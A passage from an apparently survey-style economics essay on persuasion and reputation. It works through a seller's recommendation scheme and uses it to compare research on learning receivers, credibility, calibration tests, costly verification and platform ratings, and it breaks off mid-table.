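Lin and Chen (2024) drop more of the assumptions in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*. Their receiver need not know the prior, the scheme or even her payoffs in advance, as long as the feedback after each round is good enough to learn from. The sender does not commit, and may already know how she will respond when choosing a scheme. The only restriction on the receiver is that her average regret, δ, becomes small, where δ is how much more she would have gained per round from the best fixed response to each message.

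Their example has the same payoffs as the seller's. Suppose the seller keeps to a scheme that gives the customer an average surplus of m per good if she follows it. The seller then makes 2/3 − m sales per good. A customer with an average regret of δ can refuse a share δ/m of the recommendations, so in the worst case the seller earns

(2/3 − m) × (1 − δ/m).

With a thin margin, the customer loses little by refusing, but a wide margin reduces the seller's sales. The best margin is m = √(2δ/3), which earns the seller 2/3 − 2√(2δ/3) + δ. If δ is 0.01, the seller should recommend about 38 percent of low-quality goods and can count on 0.51. If δ is 0.0001, the figures are 49 percent and 0.65.

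Lin and Chen prove that, in general, a sender who uses one fixed scheme can secure the commitment payoff minus a term of order √δ. With standard learning algorithms, δ falls like 1/√T after T rounds, so the sender's loss falls like T^(−1/4). Cutting that loss to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

How much the sender can gain depends on the learning rule. In the running example, the two sides' payoffs add up to at most 2/3 per good. The customer could have got 0 by always refusing, so she averages at least −δ and the seller at most 2/3 + δ. But these averages can hide periods in which the seller exploits the customer. Some common algorithms are mean-based, meaning they favour whichever action would have given the highest total payoff after the same message. A seller facing such a learner could be honest for the first half of the time and recommend everything in the second half. The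 customer would keep buying until her losses had used up her earlier gains. A single returning customer would break even, but if the learner is a crowd sharing one record, the early customers keep their gains and the later ones bear the losses.

When the receiver has more than two actions, the sender can do better than the commitment payoff. In an example by Lin and Chen, a sender with a commitment payoff of 0 reveals the state truthfully for half the rounds and then swaps the meanings of the two messages. A mean-based receiver gives the old evidence so much weight that she reacts to the new meanings far too late, and the sender earns about 1/2 per round. Changing the meanings fails against a receiver with low swap regret, who also checks, for each action, whether she should have done something else when she took it. Against her, the sender's gain over the commitment payoff is at most of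 order δ, where δ is now her average swap regret. Lin and Chen see this as support for the classical assumption that receivers respond optimally, since receivers who learn this way end up behaving as if they knew the scheme.

### Customers who stop believing

In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025), the seller announces a scheme to customers and follows it, but they suspect that the messages are uninformative. They compare the announced scheme with an alternative in which "buy" is just as frequent but unrelated to quality. They switch to believing the alternative once the record is more than α times as likely under it as under the announced scheme.

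Under the 2/3 scheme, each recommended good that turns out well multiplies this ratio by 2/3, and each one that turns out badly multiplies it by 4/3. A "don't buy" leaves it unchanged, because nobody buys the good and learns its quality. If α is below 4/3, customers lose trust when their first purchase is bad, which happens half the time. The seller's long-run average is then at most 1/3. Customers who have switched stop buying, so they never see evidence that could change their minds, like the motorists who no longer hire the mechanic.

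An honest seller never triggers the switch, because every outcome fits the announced scheme better than the alternative. In Ko's simulations, with a prior of 0.3 and an α of 1.39, the scheme that is best in a single period was still believed by only about 32 percent of buyers in the long run. It then earned about 0.19 per good, compared with 0.30 for full disclosure. Ko also tried a compromise that adds a message sent only for some of the high-quality goods. These messages build trust, and a patient seller should send more of them when customers switch more easily.

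This argument for honesty works only if customers lose trust on fairly weak evidence. While the seller keeps to the 2/3 scheme, the ratio does not rise or fall on average, so by a standard result the probability that it ever exceeds α is at most 1/α. If customers switch only when the alternative is ten times as likely, at least nine in ten sellers keep their customers' trust, and the scheme earns at least 0.6 on average.

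The problem also disappears if the sender wants receivers to take the action that reveals nothing. In Ko's other example, a traffic authority puts up signs to stop people speeding. Drivers who obey a sign never learn whether the police were there. Where there is no sign, drivers who speed always find no police, as the scheme specifies, so they never have a reason to switch.

### Customers who know what happened recently

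So far, each good's quality has been independent of the previous good's. Iyer, Xu and Zu (2023), in *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs*, study a state that depends on the previous state and on what the previous receiver did. A ride-hailing driver, for example, may remember demand in a district an hour ago. Receivers in the model see the history with a delay, and the sender earns more when the delay is longer.

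Suppose that a good is of high quality with probability 2/3 if the previous one was, and 1/6 if it wasn't. In the long run, a third of goods are still of high quality. If customers know nothing about past goods, their prior is 1/3 and the seller earns 2/3. If they know the quality of the last good, their prior is either 2/3 or 1/6. Customers with a prior of 2/3 buy without advice, but the seller can persuade those with a prior of 1/6 to buy only a third of the time, so average earnings fall to 5/9.

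In this example, one more period of delay restores the full 2/3, because customers' priors are then 1/2 or 1/4, and neither exceeds the belief they need to buy. The general problem is much harder, and Iyer and colleagues leave open whether an optimal scheme exists for every delay. They show that a simple scheme that ignores the history is nearly optimal when the delay is long, provided it leaves a margin for receivers with bad news. In the example, if customers know only the quality of the good five periods back, the seller can recommend 48 percent of low-quality goods to everyone and earn 0.65.

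### Customers who hold out for better advice

As Best and Quigley noted, a seller can threaten to withhold future advice from a returning customer. The customer can make threats too. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary persuasion to an ultimatum game, in which the sender makes one offer and the receiver takes it or leaves it. The receiver can always ignore the sender, which leaves both with what they would get without communication.

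In the running example, rejecting the 2/3 scheme costs the customer nothing, since it gives her no surplus, and costs the seller 2/3 per good. She can therefore refuse to listen until the seller offers a better scheme. A standard way to predict the result of such bargaining is the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If the seller recommends a share q of low-quality goods, that product is

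(1 + 2q)/3 × (1 − 2q)/3.

This is largest when q is 0, so the solution is honesty, and each side gets 1/3. If the two sides instead take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces both sides' payoffs by 10 percent, a seller who goes first can still recommend only one in twenty low-quality goods.

Lin and colleagues use this comparison to separate two advantages that the sender has in the usual model: knowing the state and making the first and only offer. If the customer made the only offer instead, she would demand honesty, but the seller would still earn 1/3 because the customer needs the seller's information. The other 1/3 of the seller's commitment payoff comes from making the offer. So commitment makes the recommendations believable and also stops the customer from haggling over the scheme. A large platform can probably refuse to haggle with any one user, so bargaining matters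 most where a few big clients deal with one adviser.

### Which results survive

| How customers differ from the standard case | What the 2/3 scheme earns | A better choice for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| They think 25 percent of goods are of high quality | 0 | Recommend a third of low-quality goods, for 0.56 |
| They infer the scheme from 1,000 recommended goods | 0.34 | Recommend 40 percent, for 0.60 |
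| They give up after one bad purchase if they have had no good one | at most 0.33 | Be honest, for 0.33 |
| They know the last good's quality, and quality persists | 0.28 | Adjust the scheme to the last good, for 0.56 |
| They return and can bargain | 0 while they hold out | Be honest or nearly so, for about 0.33 |

The exact 2/3 scheme fails in every row because it leaves customers with no margin for error. A seller can still profit from some exaggeration despite mistaken priors, learning and recent news, as long as the seller leaves a suitable margin. This result is much weaker when customers lose faith easily or can bargain. Honesty works in every row, though customers still need to know, or be able to learn, that the seller is honest.

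## The second dispute: what can receivers check afterwards?

Customers can learn that a seller is honest only from what they can see of the seller's past recommendations. Results on reputation often seem to conflict because they are based on different assumptions about what customers can see. Best and Quigley find that when customers see every past message and the true quality of every past good, even a seller known to be strategic can keep a promise to be honest. Most real records contain less than this. A university publishes how many students got each grade but not how able the students were, and a patient knows what the doctor prescribed but not whether it was the right drug.

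### When customers see only how often each message appears

Lin and Liu's *Credible Persuasion* starts from the least informative of these records, in which receivers cannot see how the sender assigns messages but can count how often each one is sent. A scheme is credible if, given how receivers respond, no other scheme with the same message frequencies would leave the sender better off. Receivers can respond to a change in the frequencies by treating every message as uninformative, so the sender can cheat safely only by shuffling the same messages among the goods.

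The seller's 2/3 scheme passes this test because shuffling the "buy" recommendations would not increase sales. Lin and Liu show that every persuasive scheme passes if the sender cares only about the receiver's action.

The seller doesn't lose anything by shuffling either, so a small change in its payoffs can overturn the result. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, a used-car dealer earns 2 from any sale. An unsold good car is worth 1 to the dealer and an unsold bad one is worth nothing. Buyers gain 1 from a good car and lose 1 from a bad one, and 30 percent of the cars are good. Out of every 100 cars, a dealer who could commit would pass all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones, sell those 60 and earn 120. But once buyers trust a pass, the dealer can fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones. Buyers still see 60 passes and 40 fails, but the dealer now earns 150 because it also keeps the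 30 good cars.

No informative scheme avoids this problem. Buyers buy after a message only if at least half of the cars with that message are good. Good cars are only 30 percent of the total, so buyers must refuse after at least one message. The dealer can then swap a good car that would have sold for a bad one that would not. Buyers foresee the swap, so the dealer sells nothing.

With two states and two actions, we only need to compare the sender's payoffs before and after one exchange. The table adds another example from Lin and Liu, a school that earns 2 for placing an able student and 1 for placing a weak one.

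| Sender | Receiver accepts the good one and refuses the bad one | Receiver accepts the bad one and refuses the good one | Is the best scheme credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Yes |
| Seller in the running example | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Yes, but only just |
| Used-car dealer | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | No |

The general condition, called cyclical monotonicity, covers longer chains of exchanges. For every list of state-action pairs (ω₁, a₁), …, (ωₙ, aₙ) that the scheme produces, the sender's payoffs v must satisfy

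Σ v(ωᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ Σ v(ωᵢ, aᵢ₊₁),

where the last state in the list takes the first action. When there are two actions, and both sides gain more from acceptance in better states, some scheme that earns the commitment payoff is credible. This can fail with more actions. In an example with four, the sender's best scheme uses two vague messages that each mix good and bad states. The sender would then gain by sorting the good states into one message and the bad states into the other, so receivers cannot trust either message to be as vague as the sender promised.

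Lin and Liu also apply the idea to the "market for lemons", George Akerlof's 1970 model of a used-goods market in which buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose buyers pay 8,000 for a car labelled "good" and 4,500 for one labelled "fair". A dealer sells a "good" car that it values at 7,000 and keeps a "fair" car that it values at 5,000. If the dealer switches the labels, it sells the 5,000 car for 8,000 and keeps the 7,000 car, gaining 2,000. To rule out such switches, the same cut-off must separate the cars that trade from those that don't, whatever their labels. Lin and Liu prove that the seller then earns no more than it could by disclosing nothing. A seller who could commit would reveal the quality of every car, sell each one for what it is worth to buyers, and capture all the gains from trade.

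Published frequencies can therefore support trust in a platform that earns the same commission on every sale, but they do much less to support trust in an owner who would rather keep the best goods.

### When customers see past messages but not past quality

A credible scheme gives the seller no reason to cheat if customers trust it, but customers may still not trust it. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2024) ask when a patient seller can be sure that customers will. In their model, short-run customers see every earlier message, never learn the quality of earlier goods, and think the seller might be a commitment type.

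Fudenberg and Levine's theorem gives little help here. If the commitment type recommends all high-quality goods and 40 percent of low-quality ones, it recommends about 60 percent of goods overall. A strategic seller who imitates it will also recommend about 60 percent. But customers may conclude that the seller is recommending about 60 percent of goods at random, in which case they should ignore the advice. However many messages they see, they cannot tell from the messages alone whether the recommendations depend on quality.

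Luo and Wolitzky solve this by looking at the seller's incentives. They call a scheme confound-defeating if it is strictly better for the seller than any other way of producing the same message frequencies, given any customer behaviour that those frequencies could justify. Customers who see "buy" 60 percent of the time can then rule out random recommendations, because a strategic seller would have no reason to make them, so a reputation for the scheme's message frequencies becomes a reputation for the scheme itself.

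We check the condition by solving an optimal transport problem, the standard problem of moving fixed supplies to fixed destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the supplies are 100 high-quality and 200 low-quality goods, and the destinations are 180 "buy" and 120 "don't buy" recommendations. Let x be the number of high-quality goods that get a "buy". Then 180 − x low-quality goods also get one. If messages don't directly affect the seller's payoff, every x from 0 to 100 gives the seller the same payoff, and the condition fails.

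A small cost of lying breaks the tie. If each recommendation of a low-quality good costs the seller 0.01, the total cost is 0.01 × (180 − x), which is lowest only at x = 100, the commitment type's own scheme. That seller pays 0.80 per 300 goods, compared with 1.20 for a seller who recommends at random. The difference is tiny, but it is enough because the condition requires only a strict preference. The seller has to bear the cost whether or not customers believe the message, as it would if it disliked lying or risked a fine for each false claim. (Pei also relies on a dislike of lying, but assumes that receivers see all past states.)

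Suppose the seller's payoff puts a weight of 1 percent on lying costs and 99 percent on sales. Luo and Wolitzky's bound then guarantees an extremely patient seller about 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.01 ≈ 0.58 per good in every equilibrium. With a commitment type who recommends 49 percent of low-quality goods, the guarantee is about 0.64.

The guarantee has two further conditions. One is that it must be possible to rank the states and the actions so that a higher state never gets a lower recommendation. The seller's schemes meet this condition, as does any scheme that sends a single message in each state. A scheme that sends the same two messages in each of two states violates it. If the sender needs such a scheme to earn the commitment payoff, and customers are nearly certain that the sender is strategic, the sender earns less than that payoff in every equilibrium.

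The other condition concerns which other types of seller customers think might exist. If they believe that some sellers recommend about 60 percent of goods without looking at them, the record is ambiguous again. Luo and Wolitzky show that reputation still works if customers think these sellers are much less likely than the useful commitment type.

The same reasoning applies to military deterrence. Other countries can see when a country fights, but not whether it had detected an attack. A reputation for fighting back deters them only if that country finds fighting relatively more attractive after an attack than when nobody has attacked. If the reverse is true, other countries assume its wars are unprovoked and see no reason to hold back. Luo and Wolitzky also revisit Morris's model of political correctness, in which concern for reputation destroys information. They find that a suitable commitment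 type and a small lying cost restore the commitment payoff.

Lin and Liu ask only whether the seller has a reason to cheat, so they accept a scheme that leaves the seller indifferent to shuffling. Luo and Wolitzky need the seller to strictly prefer not to shuffle, because their customers must be able to rule out every other explanation of the record. Free talk is therefore enough to make the 2/3 scheme credible, but not to support a reputation built on messages alone.

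### When nobody gets any feedback

An investor may not be able to tell bad advice from bad luck, and the adviser may not know whether the investor followed the advice. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, study a long relationship of this kind. They prove it is equivalent to a single round of cheap talk in which the sender can also burn a limited amount of money. In the relationship, the sender gives up future goodwill instead. They find that an ongoing relationship often helps but can never restore commitment, and that repetition adds nothing if the sender cares only about the receiver's action.

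In the running example, the seller will say "don't buy" about a low-quality good only if saying "buy" would lose it 1 in later sales. Since the customer never learns the quality, the same loss has to follow every "buy", including those for high-quality goods. The seller then loses in later sales the 1 it earns from each sale, so it averages 0, as it would by babbling.

Jain uses the message quotas described earlier to obtain the full 2/3 in the same example. In each block of 300 goods, the customer buys exactly 200 whatever the seller says, so the seller is willing to follow the 2/3 scheme.

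The difficulty comes at the end of a block. A seller who follows the scheme sends 100 "don't buy" messages only on average. If it sends more, the scheme requires the customer to buy goods that the seller has just told her are of low quality. She would rather refuse, and she could do so without consequences because the seller doesn't see what she does. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the standard that Kuvalekar and colleagues use, rules out these purchases, and the quotas can't be enforced without them.

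Jain uses uniform equilibrium instead. For any small number ε, there must be a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than ε per period on average by deviating, provided both are patient enough. The customer makes unwanted purchases rarely enough to meet this standard.

| Goods in a block | Bad goods she knowingly buys, on average | Her loss per good |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.3 | 0.011 |
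| 30,000 | 33 | 0.001 |
| 3,000,000 | 326 | 0.0001 |

Longer blocks make the loss arbitrarily small, but never zero. Jain's standard seems reasonable for a client who deals with one adviser for years and would hardly notice a loss of 0.001 per decision. It is much less convincing for short-run customers, because one customer would bear the full loss of 1 from each unwanted purchase and get nothing in return.

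Quotas also have the limits that Lin and Liu found. Jain proves that when the quality of each good is independent of the others, the uniform equilibrium payoffs are exactly the payoffs available when the sender can shuffle messages but not change their frequencies, plus averages of those payoffs. So quotas can't help the used-car dealer. If quality tends to persist from one period to the next, the receiver can also look for patterns, such as the same message appearing twice in a row, which exposes some shuffling that a simple count would miss. In one of Jain's examples, checking for patterns lets the receiver earn 7/3 per period, compared with at most 2 from counting alone.

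### When customers test forecasts against outcomes

One dry day does not prove a forecaster wrong for predicting a 70 percent chance of rain. After many such forecasts, though, anyone can check whether it rained about 70 percent of the time. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study a sender who faces this kind of check, called a calibration test. For each forecast f, the receiver compares f with how often the event happened after it. The sender passes if

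Σ (share of periods with forecast f) × (distance between f and the observed frequency) ≤ margin,

where the sum runs over all the forecasts used. The receiver has no prior and does not try to work out the sender's strategy. She takes forecasts at face value while the sender passes, and stops following them while the sender fails. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, but slowly enough that a truthful forecaster rarely fails.

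Jain and Perchet compare three forecasters over ten days in an example where tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 0.8. The first truthfully announces an 80 or 20 percent chance of rain and passes the test. The second blurs these forecasts to 60 and 40 percent and also passes, because it rains on three of the five days with a 60 percent forecast. The third announces 100 or 0 percent and fails.

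In the long run, a sender can pass with any forecasts that blend truthful ones in the right proportions (a mean-preserving contraction). These forecasts can be vaguer than the truthful ones but not more extreme. The seller in the running example knows each good's quality, so its truthful forecasts of high quality would all be 100 or 0 percent. It can instead announce "50 percent" for every high-quality good and half of the low-quality ones, and "0 percent" for the rest. Half of the goods rated "50 percent" are then high-quality, so the seller passes and sells two goods in three. If it gave that rating to 60 percent of the low-quality goods, only 45 percent of the goods rated "50 percent" would be high-quality, and the seller would eventually fail.

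Jain and Perchet prove that an informed sender's highest long-run average payoff is the commitment payoff. Their theorem covers processes with stable long-run frequencies and assumes a penalty for failing the test. With the seller's payoffs, the penalty for each period of failure would have to exceed the value of about 3.4 sales, because some senders could otherwise gain by failing at the right moments. For this seller, however, being ignored is a sufficient penalty. Whenever it passes, at least about half of the goods it has rated "50 percent" or higher must have been high quality. Only a third of all goods are high quality, so it cannot have sold more than about two thirds of all goods.

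Best and Quigley showed that, with the same record, customers who reason about the seller's incentives limit a strategic seller's payoff to 1/3. Jain and Perchet's receivers only apply the test, so the seller can earn more.

The test permits some very misleading individual forecasts. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that knows whether the chance of a good market is 5 or 95 percent. Precise forecasts help its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the platform longer. For suitable weights on these two aims, its best policy is to announce either 15 or 85 percent. In one of every nine cases where it knows the chance is 5 percent, it announces 85 percent. This badly misleads users who act on the forecast, but the platform stays calibrated because the market is good in 85 percent of all the cases where it announces that figure.

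Jain and Perchet show that a receiver who follows calibrated forecasts still earns at least as much on average, in the long run, as she would by always taking any one action. But passing a calibration test doesn't prove expertise. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass one. A seller who couldn't judge quality could pass by saying "33 percent" about every good.

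### When checking takes effort

Some customers can check a recommendation before acting on it, for example by reading outside reviews. Gao and Ma (2026), in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, ask whether easier checking improves the recommendations. Their platform can recommend a risky product, on which it earns more, or a safe one. A consumer can pay to learn the quality of the risky product, and does so if the cost is below the loss she expects to avoid. In the running example, she checks if her cost is below the probability that a recommended good is low quality, because she loses 1 by buying such a good.

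Lowering the cost of checking never increases false recommendations if the platform cannot commit. Suppose the platform earns 1 when a customer buys the recommended good and 0.50 from recommending a safe alternative. It recommends low-quality goods until half of its customers check, because a false recommendation then earns 0.50 on average, the same as the safe alternative. If the median cost of checking is 0.40, half of customers check when 40 percent of recommended goods are low-quality, so the platform recommends a third of its low-quality goods. A tool that halves every customer's cost of checking reduces that share to an eighth.

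The result can reverse if the platform can commit to a scheme in advance. It may then make fewer false recommendations to discourage checking. But if checking becomes very cheap, the platform would have to be so honest to discourage it that it may prefer to exploit the customers who still don't check. For example, suppose half of the seller's customers can check at the cost shown in the table, the other half never check, and the seller earns nothing without a sale.

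| Cost of checking | Low-quality goods recommended | Who checks | Seller earns | Average surplus of those able to check | Average surplus of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | one in three | nobody | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | one in two | half of customers | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |

When checking costs customers 0.20, the seller could deter all checking by recommending only one low-quality good in eight, which would earn it 0.42. Recommending half of them earns more, so the seller does that instead. Customers who can check benefit from the lower cost, but the others lose more than these customers gain, and the average surplus falls from 0.11 to 0.10.

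Gao and Ma find that whether this happens depends on how checking costs vary among consumers. If a new technology cuts all the costs by the same proportion, recommendations get worse when the log-elasticity of the cost distribution is decreasing. This can happen when some consumers have extremely high costs, or when the population mixes sophisticated and naive consumers. Review aggregators and standard disclosures may therefore be least helpful to customers who don't use them.

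### When the record misses some of the lies

A buyer of a refurbished phone may never discover that it has water damage, or may discover it and not complain. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a public score that misses such cases. The score rises whenever the seller admits that a good is low quality. If the seller recommends a low-quality good, somebody detects the lie with probability γ, and the score then falls. Otherwise it stays the same.

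If the seller recommends a share q of low-quality goods, its true honesty rate is 1 − q, but the score settles at about

(1 − q) ÷ (1 − q + γq).

When γ is 1/4, a seller who recommends half of its low-quality goods gets a score of 0.80 instead of 0.50. In the running example, customers who take the score at face value buy if it is at least 0.50, so the seller can exaggerate until the score falls to that level.

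| Lies that customers detect | Low-quality goods the seller can recommend | Seller earns | Customers' average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 50 percent | 0.67 | 0 |
| one in two | 67 percent | 0.78 | −0.11 |
| one in four | 80 percent | 0.87 | −0.20 |
| one in ten | 91 percent | 0.94 | −0.27 |

If customers knew that only one lie in four was discovered, they would insist on a score of 0.80, and the seller would have to go back to recommending half of its low-quality goods. Arcaklioglu and Eksin model buyers who differ in how readily they act on a recommendation. They find that when buyers correct for undiscovered lies, the seller gains nothing by managing its score and does best by being either always honest or always deceptive.

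Arcaklioglu and Eksin show that if a seller's score adjusts slowly and buyers are trusting, the seller can do no better than to hold the score at a single level, so it gains nothing extra by building up a high score and then exploiting it. In their simulations, however, cycles of honesty and exploitation benefit the seller when demand is seasonal.

Their model assumes that customers are equally likely to detect a lie whether or not anyone buys the good, but in most shops only buyers find the defects. Buyers' experience is enough to judge a "buy" recommendation as long as sales continue and buyers report what they find, because a customer needs to know only what share of recommended goods turn out well. If some disappointed buyers don't complain, that share looks higher than it is. For example, suppose the seller recommends 80 percent of its low-quality goods and one disappointed buyer in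 four complains. Complaints then follow only 15 percent of sales, although 62 percent of the goods sold are of low quality.

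## The third dispute: can a platform be trusted to keep the record?

Even if every disappointed buyer complains, later customers may not see the complaints. On most marketplaces, the platform decides which reviews to publish, how to average them and which sellers to remove.

Platforms play two roles in persuasion. When Netflix suggests a film, it is a sender with its own reputation, and viewers can judge its advice by the films they have watched. When a marketplace publishes ratings of its sellers, it keeps a record of other senders' reputations. This record can give customers a reason to believe a seller, as Best and Quigley's review aggregator does, because a lie would damage the seller's ratings. But if the platform can edit the record, customers also need a reason to believe the platform.

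Having receivers trust the platform instead of each seller may still help. A platform handles far more sales than any one of its sellers, so it has more to lose from a bad reputation, and outsiders have more evidence to judge it by. But its interests depend on how it makes money.

### A platform that suspends dishonest sellers

*Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms* (Arieli, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2024) studies a platform that aims to maximize its users' average payoff. The platform knows how much each user would gain from a high-quality product, while the seller knows only the mix of users. The seller knows the product's quality, which the platform learns only after a sale, from reviews or returns. Before each recommendation, the platform sends the seller a signal about the user.

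The choice of signals can help users even without punishment. Suppose four customers in five are like the one in the running example, and the fifth would gain only 0.50 from a high-quality good. The first kind will follow a "buy" if the seller recommends no more than half of low-quality goods, and the second kind only if the seller recommends no more than a quarter. A seller who can't tell them apart earns the most, 0.53 per customer, by recommending half and selling only to the first kind. Customers then gain nothing.

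Now suppose the platform puts all the demanding customers and three quarters of the others into one group, and tells the seller which group each customer is in. In the mixed group, the seller earns just as much by recommending a quarter of low-quality goods and keeping every customer as by recommending half and losing the demanding ones. If the seller chooses the quarter, average earnings are still 0.53, but customers now gain 0.10 on average. Arieli and colleagues show that finding the best grouping is equivalent to a monopoly pricing problem that Bergemann, Brooks and Morris solved in 2015.

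In the repeated version, the platform also requires the seller to tell the truth to customers with certain signals. If one of these customers buys a low-quality good on the seller's recommendation, the platform suspends the seller permanently. With other customers, the seller may exaggerate as much as those customers will accept.

Let V be the seller's average earnings per period from obeying, and let ū be what a suspended seller earns elsewhere. A successful lie earns 1 today but replaces V with ū from the next period on. The seller therefore obeys if

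V ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + ū.

Arieli and colleagues give one such condition for each rate of lying the seller might choose. This one is the strictest, because it covers lies that don't drive any customers away.

In the running example, a seller who is honest with everyone earns 1/3. If a suspended seller earns nothing, the threat of suspension keeps the seller honest when δ is at least 3/4, the same threshold as when customers stop listening forever. With a less patient seller, the platform can demand honesty towards only some customers.

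| Weight on the next period (δ) | Customers for whom the platform can demand honesty | Seller earns | Customers' average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | all | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 71 percent | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 0.65 | 38 percent | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 or less | none | 0.67 | 0 |

Letting the seller exaggerate to some customers makes the account more valuable, so the seller has more to lose by lying to the others. But this works only because the model assumes that the seller can commit to a rate of exaggeration when the platform doesn't demand the truth. Without that assumption, customers would ignore the seller's advice in those cases, and the advice would earn the seller nothing. Demanding the truth from the seller only some of the time would then leave the seller with less to lose from suspension, and a seller with a δ below 3/4 could not be trusted at all.

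Suspension also deters sellers less if they can earn more elsewhere. If a suspended seller earns 0.20 per period, δ must be at least 0.88 for complete honesty. If the seller earns 1/3 or more, no amount of patience is enough. A seller who can reopen under a new name the next day is close to that position.

Under the best policy, the platform needs only one signal on which it demands the truth, and it divides the remaining customers exactly as it would if it could not punish anyone. Finding the best split between the two parts is hard even with two kinds of customer, so Arieli and colleagues search numerically. In their example, the less patient the seller is, the more the demand for truth protects customers who are hard to persuade, at the expense of those who are easily persuaded. The seller loses little by being honest with the hard-to-persuade customers, because they would have tolerated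 little exaggeration anyway.

Permanent suspension is a severe punishment if the feedback is sometimes wrong. Suppose one review in twenty wrongly reports a high-quality good as low-quality. An honest seller in the running example sells one good in three, so would lose the account after 60 goods on average.

The platform must also be willing to carry out its threat. If it suspends a seller it has caught lying, it loses that seller's future sales, and forgiveness may look better for everyone. But if sellers expect forgiveness, the threat no longer deters them. Suspension is more credible on a marketplace where another seller can quickly take over the sales. Arieli and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the platform cares only about users and commits to its policy at the start.

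### A platform that lives on commission

*The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) studies a platform that seeks profit rather than the greatest benefit for its users. "Moral hazard" means the temptation to behave badly when others suffer the consequences. Sellers face it because they can take a buyer's money and deliver nothing, and the platform faces it because it earns a commission on every sale, including those by dishonest sellers.

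In the model, a purchase from a good seller gives the buyer and the seller a benefit of r < 1 each. In a purchase from a bad seller, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. The seller pays the platform a commission c on each sale. The platform labels a share α of good sellers and a share β of bad sellers as "good". Buyers know these rates and the proportion of good sellers. Sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more.

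Good and bad sellers end up coexisting. If nearly all sellers were good, buyers would ignore the labels, and bad sellers would earn more and multiply. If there are fewer good sellers, buyers purchase only from sellers with the "good" label. Good sellers then recover if

α(r − c) > β(1 − c),

meaning that their better labels make up for their thinner margins. The proportion of good sellers settles at (1 − β)/[r(1 − α) + (1 − β)], where buyers are indifferent about purchasing from a seller labelled "bad" and do so half the time.

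The table applies these formulas to a market where r is 0.8, the commission is 0.2 and the platform recognises 80 percent of good sellers.

| Bad sellers labelled "good" | Good sellers in the market | Platform's revenue per visit | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86 percent | 0.169 | 0.55 |
| 30 percent | 81 percent | 0.171 | 0.47 |
| 50 percent | 76 percent | 0.173 | 0.36 |
| 60 percent or more | too few for buyers to trust anyone | 0 | 0 |

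Mislabelling half of the bad sellers raises the platform's revenue by about 2 percent and reduces buyers' gains by a third. If the platform mislabels 60 percent, bad sellers do at least as well as good ones even among careful buyers, and good sellers can no longer recover. The platform therefore has a reason to inflate ratings, but only up to a limit.

If accuracy costs nothing, the platform does best to recognise every good seller. Its profit is then the same for any rate of mislabelling bad sellers below the limit, so it loses nothing by being completely accurate. The conflict returns when accuracy is expensive. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin suppose that a simple rating system labels 60 percent of good sellers and 40 percent of bad ones as "good", and that the platform can pay to change these rates. Over a wide range of cases, the platform profits most by paying to raise both rates, including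 the share of bad sellers labelled "good".

A higher commission, by contrast, pushes the platform to label more accurately. If the commission rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in the example, good sellers keep only 0.2 per sale while bad ones keep 0.4, and the limit on mislabelling falls from 60 to 40 percent. If it reaches 0.8, good sellers earn nothing and leave, however accurate the labels are. A platform that can set its own commission therefore tends to charge a lot and pay for accurate labels, which benefits buyers at the sellers' expense.

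The limit on inflation depends on buyers knowing how inaccurate the labels are. Buyers who believed the labels would keep buying after the good sellers had left. On the other hand, buyers in the model never return and labels don't depend on the past, so it leaves out customers who remember being cheated and stop using the platform.

### Recommending products that nobody has tried

A platform that cares only about its users can also have a reason to exaggerate. Someone has to try a new product before the platform can tell others whether it is good, but each user would rather let someone else go first. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies how a platform can solve this problem by controlling what users know.

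In their example, users arrive one at a time and choose between two options. The first is worth a fixed amount between −1 and 5, and the second a fixed amount between −5 and 5, with all values in each range equally likely. The first user takes the first option, which is better on average. If the platform published the result, the second user would try the second option only if the first had turned out to be worth less than 0, which happens one time in six.

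The platform can double that chance by keeping the result secret and recommending the second option whenever the first is worth less than 1. A user who gets this recommendation knows only that the first option is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. The second option is also worth 0 on average, so she is willing to try it. Later users are easier to persuade, because a recommendation may mean somebody has already tried the second option and found it better. Kremer and colleagues prove that only a limited number of users have to experiment, however many arrive. The average loss compared with a platform that could give orders therefore shrinks to zero as the number of users grows.

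The platform does even better if users don't know their place in the queue. A user who is equally likely to be anywhere in it wants what is best for the average user, which is also what the platform wants.

*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018) studies a platform that mixes genuine recommendations with "spam", the paper's term for recommendations of products the platform has not yet found to be good. The paper's simplest example is close to the running example. A third of new films are good. A good film is worth 1 to a viewer, a bad one is worth 0, and watching either takes time worth 0.50. The platform's own research identifies a quarter of the good films before release and never mistakes a bad film for a good one.

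A viewer will follow a recommendation if the film is good with probability at least 1/2. The platform can therefore recommend an unproven film to at most one early viewer in five. (If its research identified every good film, the limit would be one in two, as for the seller's low-quality goods.) These early viewers produce the information the platform needs to advise later ones.

| | Honest from the start | Recommends unproven films to one early viewer in five |
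|---|---|---|
| Early viewers' average gain | 0.042 | 0 |
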